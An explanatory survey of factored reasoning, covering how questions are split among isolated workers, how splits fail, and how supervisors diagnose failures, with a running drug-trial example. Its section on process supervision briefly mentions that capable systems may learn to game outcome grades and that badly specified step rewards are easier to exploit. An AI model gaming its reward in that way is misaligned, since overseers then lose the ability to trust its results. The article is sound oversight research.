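# Diagnosing and repairing failed task decompositions in factored reasoning

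## How a task is split among isolated workers, and how the split can fail

Factored reasoning, also called factored cognition, is a way of answering a hard question by dividing it into smaller ones and giving each to a person or language model that does not know the larger question. The idea took shape in research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, did much of the early work. Its *Factored Cognition* presents the idea as a thought experiment. Someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question from a field of physics they have never heard of, and will probably fail. Suppose this person has a hundred assistants, each equally able and with fifteen minutes of their own, and each assistant has a hundred more. It is an open question how much more this tree of helpers could do than the person alone, when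 most of the helpers "don't know the big picture".

The question being split is the *parent question*, and the smaller questions it is split into are *subquestions*. A *decomposition*, or split, is a set of subquestions and the order in which they depend on one another. A *worker* is the person or machine that answers a subquestion. *Isolation* is the rule that a worker sees only the subquestion and the text supplied with it, not the parent question or the other steps. A subquestion is *self-contained* if a worker can answer it without knowing anything about the wider task. *Recomposition* combines the workers' answers into an answer to the parent question.

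### The cycle, and who watches over it

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used one language model for every step. Asked whether The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes two subquestions, one asking when each band formed. It answers each in a fresh context, meaning a separate call in which it sees that subquestion but not the original question. The answers, 1996 and 2004, are added to the list of subquestions. If a later subquestion depends on an earlier answer, the model fills in that answer and runs another round, continuing until it signals that it has enough information. Finally, it reads the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and recomposes them into the answer "yes".

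Hiding the parent question lowered accuracy. Over four question-answering tests, the model got 81.8% right when it answered subquestions in isolation, against 86.0% when it reasoned step by step in a single context. But a parent question can also mislead. When the researchers added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 points for reasoning in one context and by 9.2 points with isolation, presumably because a worker that never reads the remark can't defer to it. These figures come from a single 2023 model, so the gaps may well be different today.

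Isolation has since become ordinary engineering practice, mostly for another reason. *MS-Eval* (2026) describes coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, in which a main agent splits the task and hands the parts to sub-agents with separate context windows (the text a model can take into account at once). This keeps material the main agent does not need out of its own window. It is doubtful whether isolation also improves the answers. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of independent lookups, such as the release years of five books. On facts from before the models' training data ended, a single agent and an agent that had to delegate every lookup both averaged 77%. On newer facts, the single agent averaged 75% and the delegating agent 66%.

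A decomposition needs a *supervisor*, who checks it and its answers and can change them. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterated Decomposition* that the supervisor can be the developer, the user or a language model. The supervisor may repair the decomposition, catch errors during a run, decide whether to trust the final answer, or produce feedback to train a model on. In their own work at Ought, the supervisor was a developer who already had the correct answers.

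In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a human overseer picks the subquestions and decides how to use the answers. In the experiments by Stojanovska and colleagues, a model does both. People and models can also share the work. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a model split each item and answered the pieces, passed those on which it reported low confidence to people, and then combined all the answers itself.

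### Why alignment researchers want it

One reason to split a task is that some tasks are too large for anyone to judge whole. Christiano and colleagues mention economic policy and the security of a large computer network. A person who cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good cannot train a model by grading its answers, but may be able to judge the pieces. *AGISF Week 4*, a set of course notes, gives the example of OpenAI's work on summarising books, in which people judged a model's summary of a book with the help of summaries of its chapters. This took far less time than reading the book.

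Iterated amplification, proposed by Christiano and colleagues, turns this into a training method. A person answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of a model, and the model then learns to produce the resulting answers on its own. Each round starts from a slightly better model, so the person can take on slightly harder questions. The 2018 experiments replaced the person with a hand-written algorithm and used problems such as finding the distance between two points in a network. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't show whether people can split messier questions.

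Splitting a task also helps because small steps are easier to check than long arguments. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines process supervision as feedback on each step of the reasoning and outcome supervision as feedback on the final result. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues for checking the process because people can't wait thirty years to grade a thirty-year forecast, and because a capable system may learn to game the grade when people can grade outcomes.

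In mathematics, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that process supervision clearly outperformed outcome supervision at every amount of training data it tried. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes models that score individual steps as now a key component in training language models and guiding their reasoning, although human labels for steps remain hard to collect at scale. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that rewards for steps, if badly specified, are easier to exploit than rewards for outcomes.

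Splitting a task is useful only as long as people can judge each piece more reliably than the whole, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) observes. How far that holds for alignment research is an open question. The subquestions must also be enough, together, to answer the parent question. If they aren't, a supervisor can correctly approve every answer in the decomposition and the answer to the parent question can still be wrong.

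### One drug trial, three bad splits

Reppert and colleagues asked whether the drug trial described in a medical paper used a placebo and, if so, what the placebo was. They define a placebo, roughly, as something the control group receives instead of the treatment, made to resemble it but without the active ingredient, so that participants cannot tell which group they are in. The answer helps a reader decide how far to trust the trial's result, since a comparison with a placebo is usually stronger evidence than a comparison with no treatment. Each medical paper is long, so the decomposition sends its paragraphs to separate workers, each with a subquestion, and combines their answers.

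Suppose paragraph 12 of such a paper says the plan is for the control group to drink a syrup that looks and tastes like the medicine but contains no drug. Paragraph 31, on recruitment, reports that the supplier could not deliver the syrup. The organisers therefore ran the trial open-label (everybody knew who was getting the drug) and gave the control group ordinary care. The correct answer to the parent question is that the trial used no placebo. This paper is invented, but real ones contain similarly misleading passages, and a split can fail on them in at least three ways.

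The most obvious failure is a subquestion that can't be answered on its own. Suppose a worker receives paragraph 20, about dosing, with the subquestion "Was it given to them?" The writer of the subquestion knew from the parent question that "it" meant the placebo and "them" meant the control group, but the isolated worker doesn't. A careful worker will reply that the question can't be answered as written, and a careless one will guess. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw their model write subquestions that needed more context than the worker had. Sometimes the model then repeated them without fixing the wording, and again got no answer.

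A split can also fail when the subquestion is clearly worded. Suppose a worker sees only paragraph 12 of a paper and is asked, "Did the control group in this trial receive a placebo?" The paragraph describes a syrup without the drug, so the worker answers yes. Paragraph 31 would have changed the answer to no, but it went to another worker, who was answering a subquestion about how many patients enrolled. The first worker reasoned well from the available text, so nothing in the reply suggests that evidence is missing. A similar failure can happen with real papers. Reppert and colleagues note that some of the papers they used report several trials, only some of which are blinded, meaning that participants do not know which treatment they are getting. A worker who reads a paragraph about a blinded trial without the sentence identifying that trial can easily give a confident answer about the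 wrong one.

A split can also fail by changing the task. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a trial used a placebo, and each worker answers "Does this paragraph mention a placebo?" for one paragraph of the paper. Every worker can answer correctly and no evidence is lost, but the combined answers only establish whether the paper mentions a placebo. Control patients in one trial from Reppert and colleagues' collection were put on a waiting list, and the paper listed the absence of a placebo condition among its limitations. The workers would find the word there and the combined answer would be yes, although the trial had no placebo.

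Current systems make this last kind of mistake on much simpler tasks. Stojanovska and colleagues asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a book from 2026. The delegating model, GPT-5, sent its worker a question about a song of the same name, and the worker correctly gave the song's year, 2015. When GPT-5 delegated questions about books too new for its training data and added what type of work the title referred to, it identified the type correctly only 4 to 6% of the time.

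The task can drift less obviously when the parent question calls for an overall judgement. In the study by Xu and colleagues, splitting the task raised people's accuracy by 10 points on a test of factual search and by 25 on questions about long texts, but did not raise it on three tests of spotting deception. They tentatively suggest that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive. They ran this comparison only on the items where the model was least confident, so each figure is based on a few dozen cases at most.

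*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, has the model state the overall objective and explain how each subtask bears on it. Workers who can read these explanations are less isolated. They may notice that a subtask has drifted from the objective, but they may also start relying on the larger question that isolation was meant to hide.

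### Mistakes that a good split does not prevent

A sound decomposition can still produce a wrong answer if a worker makes a mistake. Suppose the worker with paragraph 31 gets the subquestion "According to this paragraph, what did the control group receive?" and replies "a syrup", overlooking the statement that the syrup never arrived. The subquestion is clear and bears directly on the parent question, and the paragraph contains the evidence needed to answer it.

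Recomposition can also fail when every worker does well. Suppose one worker correctly reports that the trial ran open-label with ordinary care, five report a planned syrup, and whoever combines the answers goes with the majority. Stojanovska and colleagues recorded a starker case. A worker correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the model that had delegated the question overruled it in favour of 2022, and its reasoning included the words "Subagent is wrong." Such overruling was rare in their data, with the delegating models challenging about 0.3% of correct answers on older facts and 0.2% on newer ones.

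These failures need very different remedies. A more capable worker or a second attempt may well correct the misreading of paragraph 31. Neither will help the worker who was given only paragraph 12, and neither will make a correct answer to "Does the paper mention a placebo?" useful to the reader. Yet a supervisor who looks only at the final output may see the same confident report in every case, stating that the control group drank a syrup.

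Christiano and colleagues assume that splitting a task is strictly easier than solving it unaided. One objection is that repairing a bad split may require the understanding of the whole task that splitting was supposed to make unnecessary. To see that paragraph 31 belongs with the subquestion about paragraph 12, for example, someone has to know what both paragraphs contain and why one undoes the other.

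## Telling a bad split from a bad answer

A supervisor with a *gold answer*, meaning an answer they know to be correct, can see when the system got a paper wrong, but not whether the split, a worker or the recomposition was at fault. *Oracle substitution* is a way to find out. The supervisor replaces one part of the system with a source of correct outputs (the oracle), leaves the rest alone, runs everything again and checks whether the answer is now right.

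### Replacing one part at a time

In the drug-trial example, the supervisor can test the workers first by giving each subquestion and its paragraph, unchanged, to a careful medical reader instead of the language model. This reader has to work in isolation too. Someone who knows that the parent question is about placebos, or who can read the rest of the paper, will make up for a bad subquestion without noticing, and the supervisor will then blame the workers for a fault in the split.

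Next, the supervisor gives the original workers a split known to be good, perhaps one written by someone who had read the whole paper. In a good split for the invented paper, the same worker would read paragraphs 12 and 31 and answer what the control group actually received.

In a made-up example, the system reads 100 papers and gets 60 right, and the supervisor runs both tests on the 40 failures.

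| Does a reliable answerer fix it? | Does a good split fix it? | Papers (invented) | What probably failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 10 | The workers |
| No | Yes | 16 | The split |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Subquestions that only a careful worker could handle |
| No | No | 8 | The split and the workers together, or the recomposition |

A misreading of paragraph 31 belongs in the first row. The worker who saw only paragraph 12 belongs in the second, because that paragraph alone would mislead the careful reader too.

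For six papers, either rewriting the subquestion or giving it to a better worker corrects the answer. For example, the subquestion might be "What was the control?", asked about a paragraph that mentions both the control group and a statistical control for age. A careful reader can tell which one is meant, but a weaker worker picks the wrong one. The supervisor can choose whichever fix is cheaper.

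For the eight papers that neither change fixes, the supervisor needs to run the good split and the careful reader together. If this fixes five of them, both the split and the workers had failed on those five. The other three are still wrong despite good subquestions and correct answers to all of them, so the error is in either the recomposition (a majority vote for the syrup, for example) or the gold answer.

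Language models also vary from one run to the next, so some failures disappear on a plain rerun. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a data set on which plain reruns repaired 6.9% of failures. The supervisor should therefore also rerun the unchanged system, and credit a substitution only with the improvement beyond what reruns achieve. The supervisor should also recheck some of the 60 successes, since the system may have got them right by luck.

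This diagnosis requires gold answers, a reliable answerer and a good split, so it works only on practice questions that somebody can already solve. Ought had such questions when it used an oracle on its own system. On a question that nobody can answer yet, the supervisor has to hope that the system fails in the same ways as it did on the practice questions.

### What turned up in real failures

Dua, Gupta and colleagues (2022) ran a similar experiment in *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions*, using stronger and weaker modules in place of oracles. In their system, one module writes a simple question, another answers it, and the first uses the answer to write the next question. They tested it on DROP, a set of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic based on short passages. They used two versions of each module, one that worked from examples in its prompt and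 a better one they had fine-tuned (trained further for the task).

With the weaker splitter and the weaker answerer, the system scored 30.8 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit. Upgrading only the splitter raised the score to 31.4, upgrading only the answerer raised it to 40.3, and upgrading both raised it to 51.3. The better splitter added 11 points with the better answerer but only 0.6 with the weaker one, so a developer who had upgraded only the splitter would have wrongly concluded that the split hardly mattered. Part of the 11-point gain may come from the fine-tuned modules having trained together as one model.

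The researchers also read 50 wrong answers from each version and sorted them by cause. In the version that worked from prompts, the answerer made a mistake in 40% of cases, the decomposition was wrong in 30%, and the system's examples did not cover the kind of reasoning needed in 28%. For the fine-tuned version, the shares were 22%, 30% and 46%. Since 30% of 50 is only 15 cases, the true share of bad decompositions could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. It would be higher if it included the uncovered cases, since a system with no example of how to break up a certain kind of question may well fail by splitting it badly. Counted that way, bad splits caused more than half of the errors in both versions.

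In one of their examples, a split fails even though the answers to its subquestions fit the text. The question was which port a group of Korean immigrants left first, Chemulpo or Veracruz. The fine-tuned version asked what year they left each port, got 1905 both times, found that neither year was earlier, and answered Veracruz. The passage describes the immigrants leaving Chemulpo and then taking a train to Veracruz. Better answers to the subquestions would not have helped, because comparing years cannot show the order of two events in the same year.

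Dua and colleagues checked 50 correct answers from each version and found a faulty decomposition behind 12% in the version that worked from prompts and 4% in the fine-tuned one. In most of these cases, the "subquestion" just repeated the original question. That can be harmless, since "Who made the longest field goal?" needs no splitting if the passage mentions only one field goal. But a correct final answer is still rather weak evidence of a good split, and a supervisor who looks only at failures will miss some bad splits.

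The *compositionality gap*, which Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, also sets aside the workers' mistakes, but without an oracle. It is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose subquestions it answers correctly. If a model knows when both bands formed for 200 pairs like The Shins and Paramore, but names the wrong band in 50 of them when asked which is older, its gap is 25%. Missing facts can't explain those 50 errors, so the gap isolates the difficulty of putting the facts together. It doesn't show whether the model failed to see which facts it needed or found them and combined them badly. Telling these apart requires a written decomposition.

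### Which errors repetition removes

The easiest response to a failure is to try again, and this works very well for random mistakes. If a task has *n* steps, each is right with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, then all the steps are right with probability *p* to the power *n*. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time will therefore complete 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

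Voting raises *p*, the chance that a step is correct. If three workers answer each subquestion and the majority wins, the vote is wrong only when at least two of them make a mistake on the same step. If each worker is 99% accurate, that happens about 0.03% of the time, and the chance of getting 100 steps all correct rises from 37% to 97%.

All this depends on the workers making their mistakes at random. If every worker gets paragraph 12 but not paragraph 31, they will all report a placebo, however many workers there are. The unanimous vote will make the wrong answer look more trustworthy. If the wording of a subquestion misleads more than half of the workers, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

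A supervisor with a gold answer can get an easy clue to the cause of a failure by comparing repeated attempts at a subquestion. If the attempts disagree, the worker is probably unreliable on that subquestion. If they all agree and the final answer is still wrong, the fault more likely lies in the subquestion or the text that came with it, though copies of one model can also make the same mistake.

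*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took voting further than anyone had before. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, handled each move as a separate step. It received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, and returned the next move and the resulting position.

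For every move, the researchers kept sampling answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with one another. If a single sample is right with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, the right answer then wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

and a task of *s* steps comes out entirely right with this probability raised to the power *s*. At one error in a thousand, which is roughly what the model managed, a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of a flawless run and a lead of three about 99.9%. The lead that a task requires grows only with the logarithm of its length, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. The researchers used a lead of three, and the model made all the moves without an error.

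Even here the mistakes were somewhat correlated. When the researchers accepted very long answers, the first two votes on a move were both wrong much more often than independent errors would explain. One move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format removed some of these shared errors, apparently because both are signs that the model's reasoning has gone wrong.

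Meyerson and colleagues, however, split the puzzle for the model. They made each move one step and wrote the strategy into every prompt, because they wanted to test execution separately from insight. Their strategy works for an even number of disks. The usual one for an odd number differs only in the direction the smallest disk moves around the pegs. If they had used that one by mistake, the tower would have ended up on the wrong peg after a million moves, even if every call had followed the strategy correctly and every vote had been unanimous.

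In preliminary experiments on multiplying large numbers, models proposed splits and voted among them, with results the researchers call promising. Voting can weed out an occasional bad split, but it won't help when most of the proposals share a fault.

### Asking a model which step failed

Oracle substitution takes many reruns, and a run by several agents can easily have a hundred steps. So researchers have tried giving a language model the *trace*, the record of each step's input and output, and asking it where the run went wrong.

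Some of this work lists the ways agents fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe one such list, MAST, whose creators drew 14 failure modes from 150 traces. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the work on MAST found that poor coordination and faulty system design do as much harm as individual models' errors. The same survey mentions a study of 10,000 runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

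The list in *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates "insufficient context", where the model's input lacked essential information, from "context miss", where the model overlooked information it had. For isolated workers, this is the distinction that matters most. The worker who saw only paragraph 12 had insufficient context, while the failure of the worker who read paragraph 31 and still replied "a syrup" was a context miss.

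Who&When is a common test of whether models can find the responsible step. It is a 2025 set of 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones. For each run, people marked the agent at fault and the step where it went wrong. *AgenTracer* (2025) lists the scores of several models that were not given the correct solution. DeepSeek-R1 named the right agent in 65% of the automatic runs and 53% of the hand-built ones, but the right step in only 30% and 7%. GPT-4.1 found the right step in 22% and 3%. *AgenTracer* also introduces a small model trained for this job, which beat much larger commercial models by up to 18%.

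Bi and colleagues had models check each trace for one kind of failure at a time, then choose the decisive one. Depending on the model, this found the exact step in 25 to 38% of the automatic runs and 22 to 26% of the hand-built ones. On 303 further runs in which the researchers had inserted the error, it found the step in 28 to 35%, while models that read the whole trace at once found it in less than 4%. The newer, stronger GPT-5.1 was often no better at this than GPT-4o.

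Some of these low scores may reflect the labels more than the models. Who&When generally marks the first mistake in a run, while Bi and colleagues' method looks for the most consequential one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that language models look so bad at this largely because benchmarks accept only one. In the drug-trial example, a reader could reasonably blame whoever sent paragraphs 12 and 31 to different workers. But the worker who reported a placebo without mentioning that the paragraph only described a plan also seems partly at fault.

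The task is also harder when a run can contain several errors. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every error in a run, with its location and type. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score for getting both right in their main comparison, about 15%, using a map of which errors tend to lead to which.

Another way to avoid disputed labels is to cause the failure on purpose. *Who&When Pro* replayed successful runs up to some step and then inserted one error, producing 12,326 failed runs. It kept only the errors that made a successful run fail, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so the cause of each failure is known.

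Unfortunately, inserted errors are easy to recognise from their wording alone. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, all from an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the faulty step in 56 to 59% of them. A simple classifier that used only the words of each step, with no information about the task or the other steps, found it in all 311. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of the errors that agents had made unprompted. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the inserted errors and 55% of the unprompted ones.

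This makes training a model on inserted errors a less promising way to find bad splits. A detector that has learned to flag odd-sounding steps would probably not flag the worker who saw only paragraph 12, because that worker's answer was sensible.

Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis without labels, by testing whether its proposed fix works. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a different action. The researchers restore the run to just before that step, substitute the new action and let the original agent continue, repeating this five times. As a control, they also replay the agent's own action five times and subtract its success rate from that of the new action. They tested 13 frontier models on 62 failures in the simulated back office of an online shop, where runs averaged 66 steps. The highest scorer, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points, though the sample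 was too small to rank the models reliably. For five of the failures, no model proposed a fix that worked.

These results are more encouraging than the step-naming scores, but the task is also more forgiving, because a change at any step counts if it rescues the run. The runs also involved only one agent. More importantly, the researchers strip free text out of the proposed action so that the diagnosing model can't pass on advice, and a single action can't convey a new plan. The experiment therefore measures how well models find a step worth changing, but doesn't test whether they would notice that the whole split was wrong.

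A model that explains failures well may still not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs as they happened, each with one chance to replace an action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of the five at intervening.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that such reruns must support a diagnosis, either by testing the case at hand or by having validated the diagnostic method. A person or model that only reads a finished trace cannot tell what caused a failure from what merely happened alongside it. For instance, MAST's creators reported that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs".

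Reruns can mislead as well. In one test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states whose checksums matched the originals. Depending on how often the simulated tools failed at random, 9 or 20 of the 24 reruns still diverged from the original run, because the saved state left out the position of the random number generator. Once they saved that too, all 24 matched. A supervisor who replaces one part of a system with an oracle likewise has to make sure that the other parts stayed the same.

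## Subquestions that cannot be answered alone

Oracle substitution requires a known correct answer. A supervisor can find a bad split without one when a subquestion cannot be answered alone, because the worker who receives it can notice the fault. The worker who got paragraph 20, on dosing, with the subquestion "Was it given to them?" can report the unclear pronouns before anybody knows whether the trial used a placebo.

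Pronouns are the most obvious reason a worker can't answer a subquestion alone, but there are others. "What did the second group take?" depends on an order of groups that the worker hasn't seen. "Which trial does this paper report?" has more than one correct answer if the paper reports several. "Describe the control group" doesn't specify the form of the answer, so a worker might write one word or a page when whoever combines the answers needed a yes or no.

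### Testing a subquestion on a stranger

The direct test is to give the subquestion, with the text that will accompany it, to someone who hasn't seen the parent question, and to let them reply that they can't answer it. The person who wrote the subquestion is a poor tester because they already know what a word like "it" refers to. Testing every subquestion is practical with a language model in a fresh context, provided that the model flags the unclear ones.

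Radhakrishnan and colleagues built a version of this test into their system. They instructed the answering model to reply "Unknown" if it lacked the necessary context, or if it could neither answer nor make a reasonable guess. In one of their examples, "Unknown" is the right reply to "What is the dog's name?" Because the same reply covers both a vague question and a missing fact, the supervisor can't tell whether to rewrite the subquestion or look for the answer elsewhere. Two separate replies, such as "It's unclear what this refers to" and "The answer isn't in the paragraph", would solve that.

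Min, Zhong and colleagues ran the test on people in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring* (2019). Their system, DecompRC, answers questions from HotpotQA, where most questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. It makes subquestions by taking pieces of the original question and lightly editing them. For example, it splits a question about which team a tournament's most valuable player plays for into two subquestions, one asking who the player was and the other asking for that player's team.

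The researchers took 50 questions of this chained type, with subquestions that annotators had marked out by hand. Participants saw each subquestion without the original question. They were not allowed to combine information from different paragraphs, and they marked a subquestion as a failure if they couldn't answer it. They scored 72.67 out of 100 on a measure that gives partial credit. Min and colleagues treat this as an upper bound on what such subquestions can achieve when the worker reads as well as a person. They traced the 15 failures to these causes:

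| Cause of failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The first subquestion had several possible answers | 3 |
| The subquestions left out some information | 2 |
| A subquestion required more than one paragraph | 2 |
| The participant made a mistake | 3 |
| The answer matched the gold answer only in part | 3 |
| The gold answer was wrong | 1 |
| The question was confusing | 1 |

Min and colleagues attribute the seven cases in the first three rows to the decomposition. These make up 14% of the 50 questions, but with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be from about 7% to 26%.

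One of the seven questions asked which animal races for a national title as part of a certain kind of college football game. The first subquestion asked for the game, but the paragraphs mentioned several games of that kind, only one of which included an animal race. A worker who hasn't seen the original question can't choose between them. Clearer wording wouldn't help, because the subquestion is already clear. The supervisor could instead ask for every such game, then ask whether animals race at each one. Min and colleagues suggest also showing the worker the original question, which would probably work, but the worker would no longer be answering the subquestion in isolation.

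Better-worded subquestions generally made little difference in their system. On a sample of 50 chained questions, the system scored 70.4 with the hand-marked pieces and 70.8 with subquestions people wrote freely.

### Making the writer name a source

Some subquestions are clear and have only one correct answer, but nobody can find it. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) presents 2,780 yes-or-no questions that crowdworkers split into steps. An obvious way to split the title question is to ask which items Aristotle used and then whether a laptop was among them, but no source lists everything he used. It is much easier to find out when he lived and when the laptop was invented.

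To discourage steps like the one about Aristotle's belongings, the researchers required the writers to name the Wikipedia page where they expected to find the answer to each step. The writers didn't have to read the page, so this took little extra time. A writer who tries to name a page for "What items did Aristotle use?" will probably notice the problem. Software also checked that later steps used the answer to each earlier one, and that no step depended on its own answer.

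Three other workers then searched Wikipedia for evidence, and together they found some for every step in 88.3% of the questions. This result can't be attributed to the page-naming rule alone, because the writers also saw the facts the question's author had in mind. In another check, workers answered the steps using only the paragraphs that had been found, and reached the right final answer in 82 of 100 cases. However, they could see the original question, so they may have understood some steps that would have confused a worker who saw only one step.

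In the drug-trial example, a supervisor could require the writer of each subquestion to name the part of the paper that should contain the answer. Whoever wrote "Was it given to them?" might then realise that a paragraph about dosing is the wrong place to look. The rule is less useful when a second paragraph that the writer doesn't know about changes the answer.

### Rewriting the subquestion

The simplest repair is to fill earlier answers into later subquestions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed their model how to do this with a question about the maiden name of the wife of the NBA's all-time leading scorer. The first subquestion asks who the player is. Once that is answered, the model rewrites the next subquestion as "Who is the wife of LeBron James?", and later the last one as "What is the maiden name of Savannah James?" The researchers told the model that somebody else would see each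 subquestion without the original problem. They also told it never to write "the teacher" without saying which teacher, and to quote any relevant passage in full.

They had extended this prompt whenever they noticed a new kind of failure, including subquestions that made no sense in isolation, but the model still wrote some subquestions like that. Even in one of their own examples, the second step is to find the largest number in the answer to the second step, when it should refer to the first. The software that Geva and colleagues used would have caught this mistake, because the step depends on its own answer.

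Filling in earlier answers also carries their mistakes into later subquestions. If the first worker names the wrong player, those subquestions will be clear but about the wrong family.

Sometimes the missing information is in the surrounding text, not in an earlier answer. *Decontextualisation* means rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning when read alone. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) require that a reader can interpret the new sentence with no context, and that it is true in exactly the circumstances in which the original was true in its context. For example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" becomes a sentence about the Croatia national football team's best result in the FIFA World Cup.

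The second condition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, replying that its best result was reaching a final implies that it hasn't. The rewritten sentence doesn't have to preserve that implication. This matters for factored reasoning because a worker's answer may have an important implication that a reader can see only by knowing the question.

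Choi and colleagues showed annotators a Wikipedia page with one sentence marked. The annotators first decided whether small edits could make the sentence stand alone. If so, they replaced pronouns, completed names, removed words such as "therefore", or added a missing phrase such as "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". This took four minutes per sentence on average. Of the 11,290 sentences in the training set, 60% stood alone after editing and 31% needed no edits. The annotators judged that the other 9% could not be fixed this way, often because they belonged to a story or relied heavily on the preceding sentences.

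These shares are probably too optimistic for medical papers. The researchers left out plot summaries and chose topics that require little background knowledge. They found that people had more trouble with technical articles, including medical ones, and that news and fiction were harder than encyclopaedia text. The annotators also disagreed fairly often about whether a sentence could stand alone.

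The best model in the study produced a sufficient and correct rewrite in 67.5% of 100 sampled cases, compared with 78.5% for the annotators. It most often failed by leaving out a necessary edit. Later work such as *Get the gist?* (2023) used large language models, which need only a few examples instead of thousands of annotated sentences. Today's models are surely better. Ought has also measured how decontextualisation affects its system.

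The subquestion about paragraph 20 shows what these repairs can do, one after another:

| Repair | Subquestion |
|---|---|
| None | Was it given to them? |
| Replace the pronouns | Was the placebo given to the control group? |
| Fill in what another worker found | The plan was for the control group to drink a syrup containing no drug. Did they receive this syrup? |
| Say what to return | The plan was for the control group to drink a syrup containing no drug. According to this paragraph, did they receive this syrup? Reply "yes", "no" or "the paragraph doesn't say", and quote the sentence that supports your reply. |

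Replacing the pronouns makes the subquestion clear, but it still assumes that the trial had a placebo, and whether it had one is what the parent question asks. Any rewrite that preserves the original's meaning will keep this assumption. The third version avoids it by describing the plan and asking what happened. The fourth gives workers an acceptable way to report that they found nothing in the paragraph.

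### What developers tell their subagents

Developers of multi-agent systems have run into the same problem. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search the web. At first, the developers let the lead agent give short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. Each had interpreted the instruction reasonably, but the lead agent had not told them which period to cover or what the others were doing.

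Anthropic concluded that a subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Teaching slides from UT Austin compare a vague request with a better one. The vague request asks the subagent to research subagents, report "what matters" and be thorough. The better one asks for measured costs of agent teams from official Anthropic sources, in at most five claims, each with a link and the exact supporting passage. It also tells the subagent to stop after three sources.

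Newer systems give the worker a package of material. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that translate mathematics into a form a computer can check. A subagent can't see the lead agent's conversation, so it depends on the instructions, notes and files it receives. The notes can include statements known to be false, with counterexamples, or a memo from an earlier agent that searched for useful results. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the lead agent specifies the instruction, context, tools and model for every subagent, and can learn from experience which context to pass on.

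These reports are useful as engineering advice, but they don't measure how much each addition helps. A longer package can also weaken isolation. If the notes for the worker on paragraph 20 explain why the syrup matters, that worker may start answering the parent question instead of reporting what the paragraph contains.

### What isolation costs

Making subquestions self-contained takes work, and accuracy can still suffer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used the same 1,200 questions to test isolated workers, step-by-step reasoning in one context (*chain of thought*), and a method in between, in which the model writes and answers subquestions in a single context.

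They also measured *faithfulness*, or how closely a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one test, they inserted a mistake into the reasoning, let the model continue, and counted how often its final answer changed. In another, they cut the reasoning short at each step and checked whether the model already gave its final answer. A higher score on this test means the model needed more of its reasoning. The table also includes their test with a wrong suggestion from the user.

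| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Score when reasoning was cut short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

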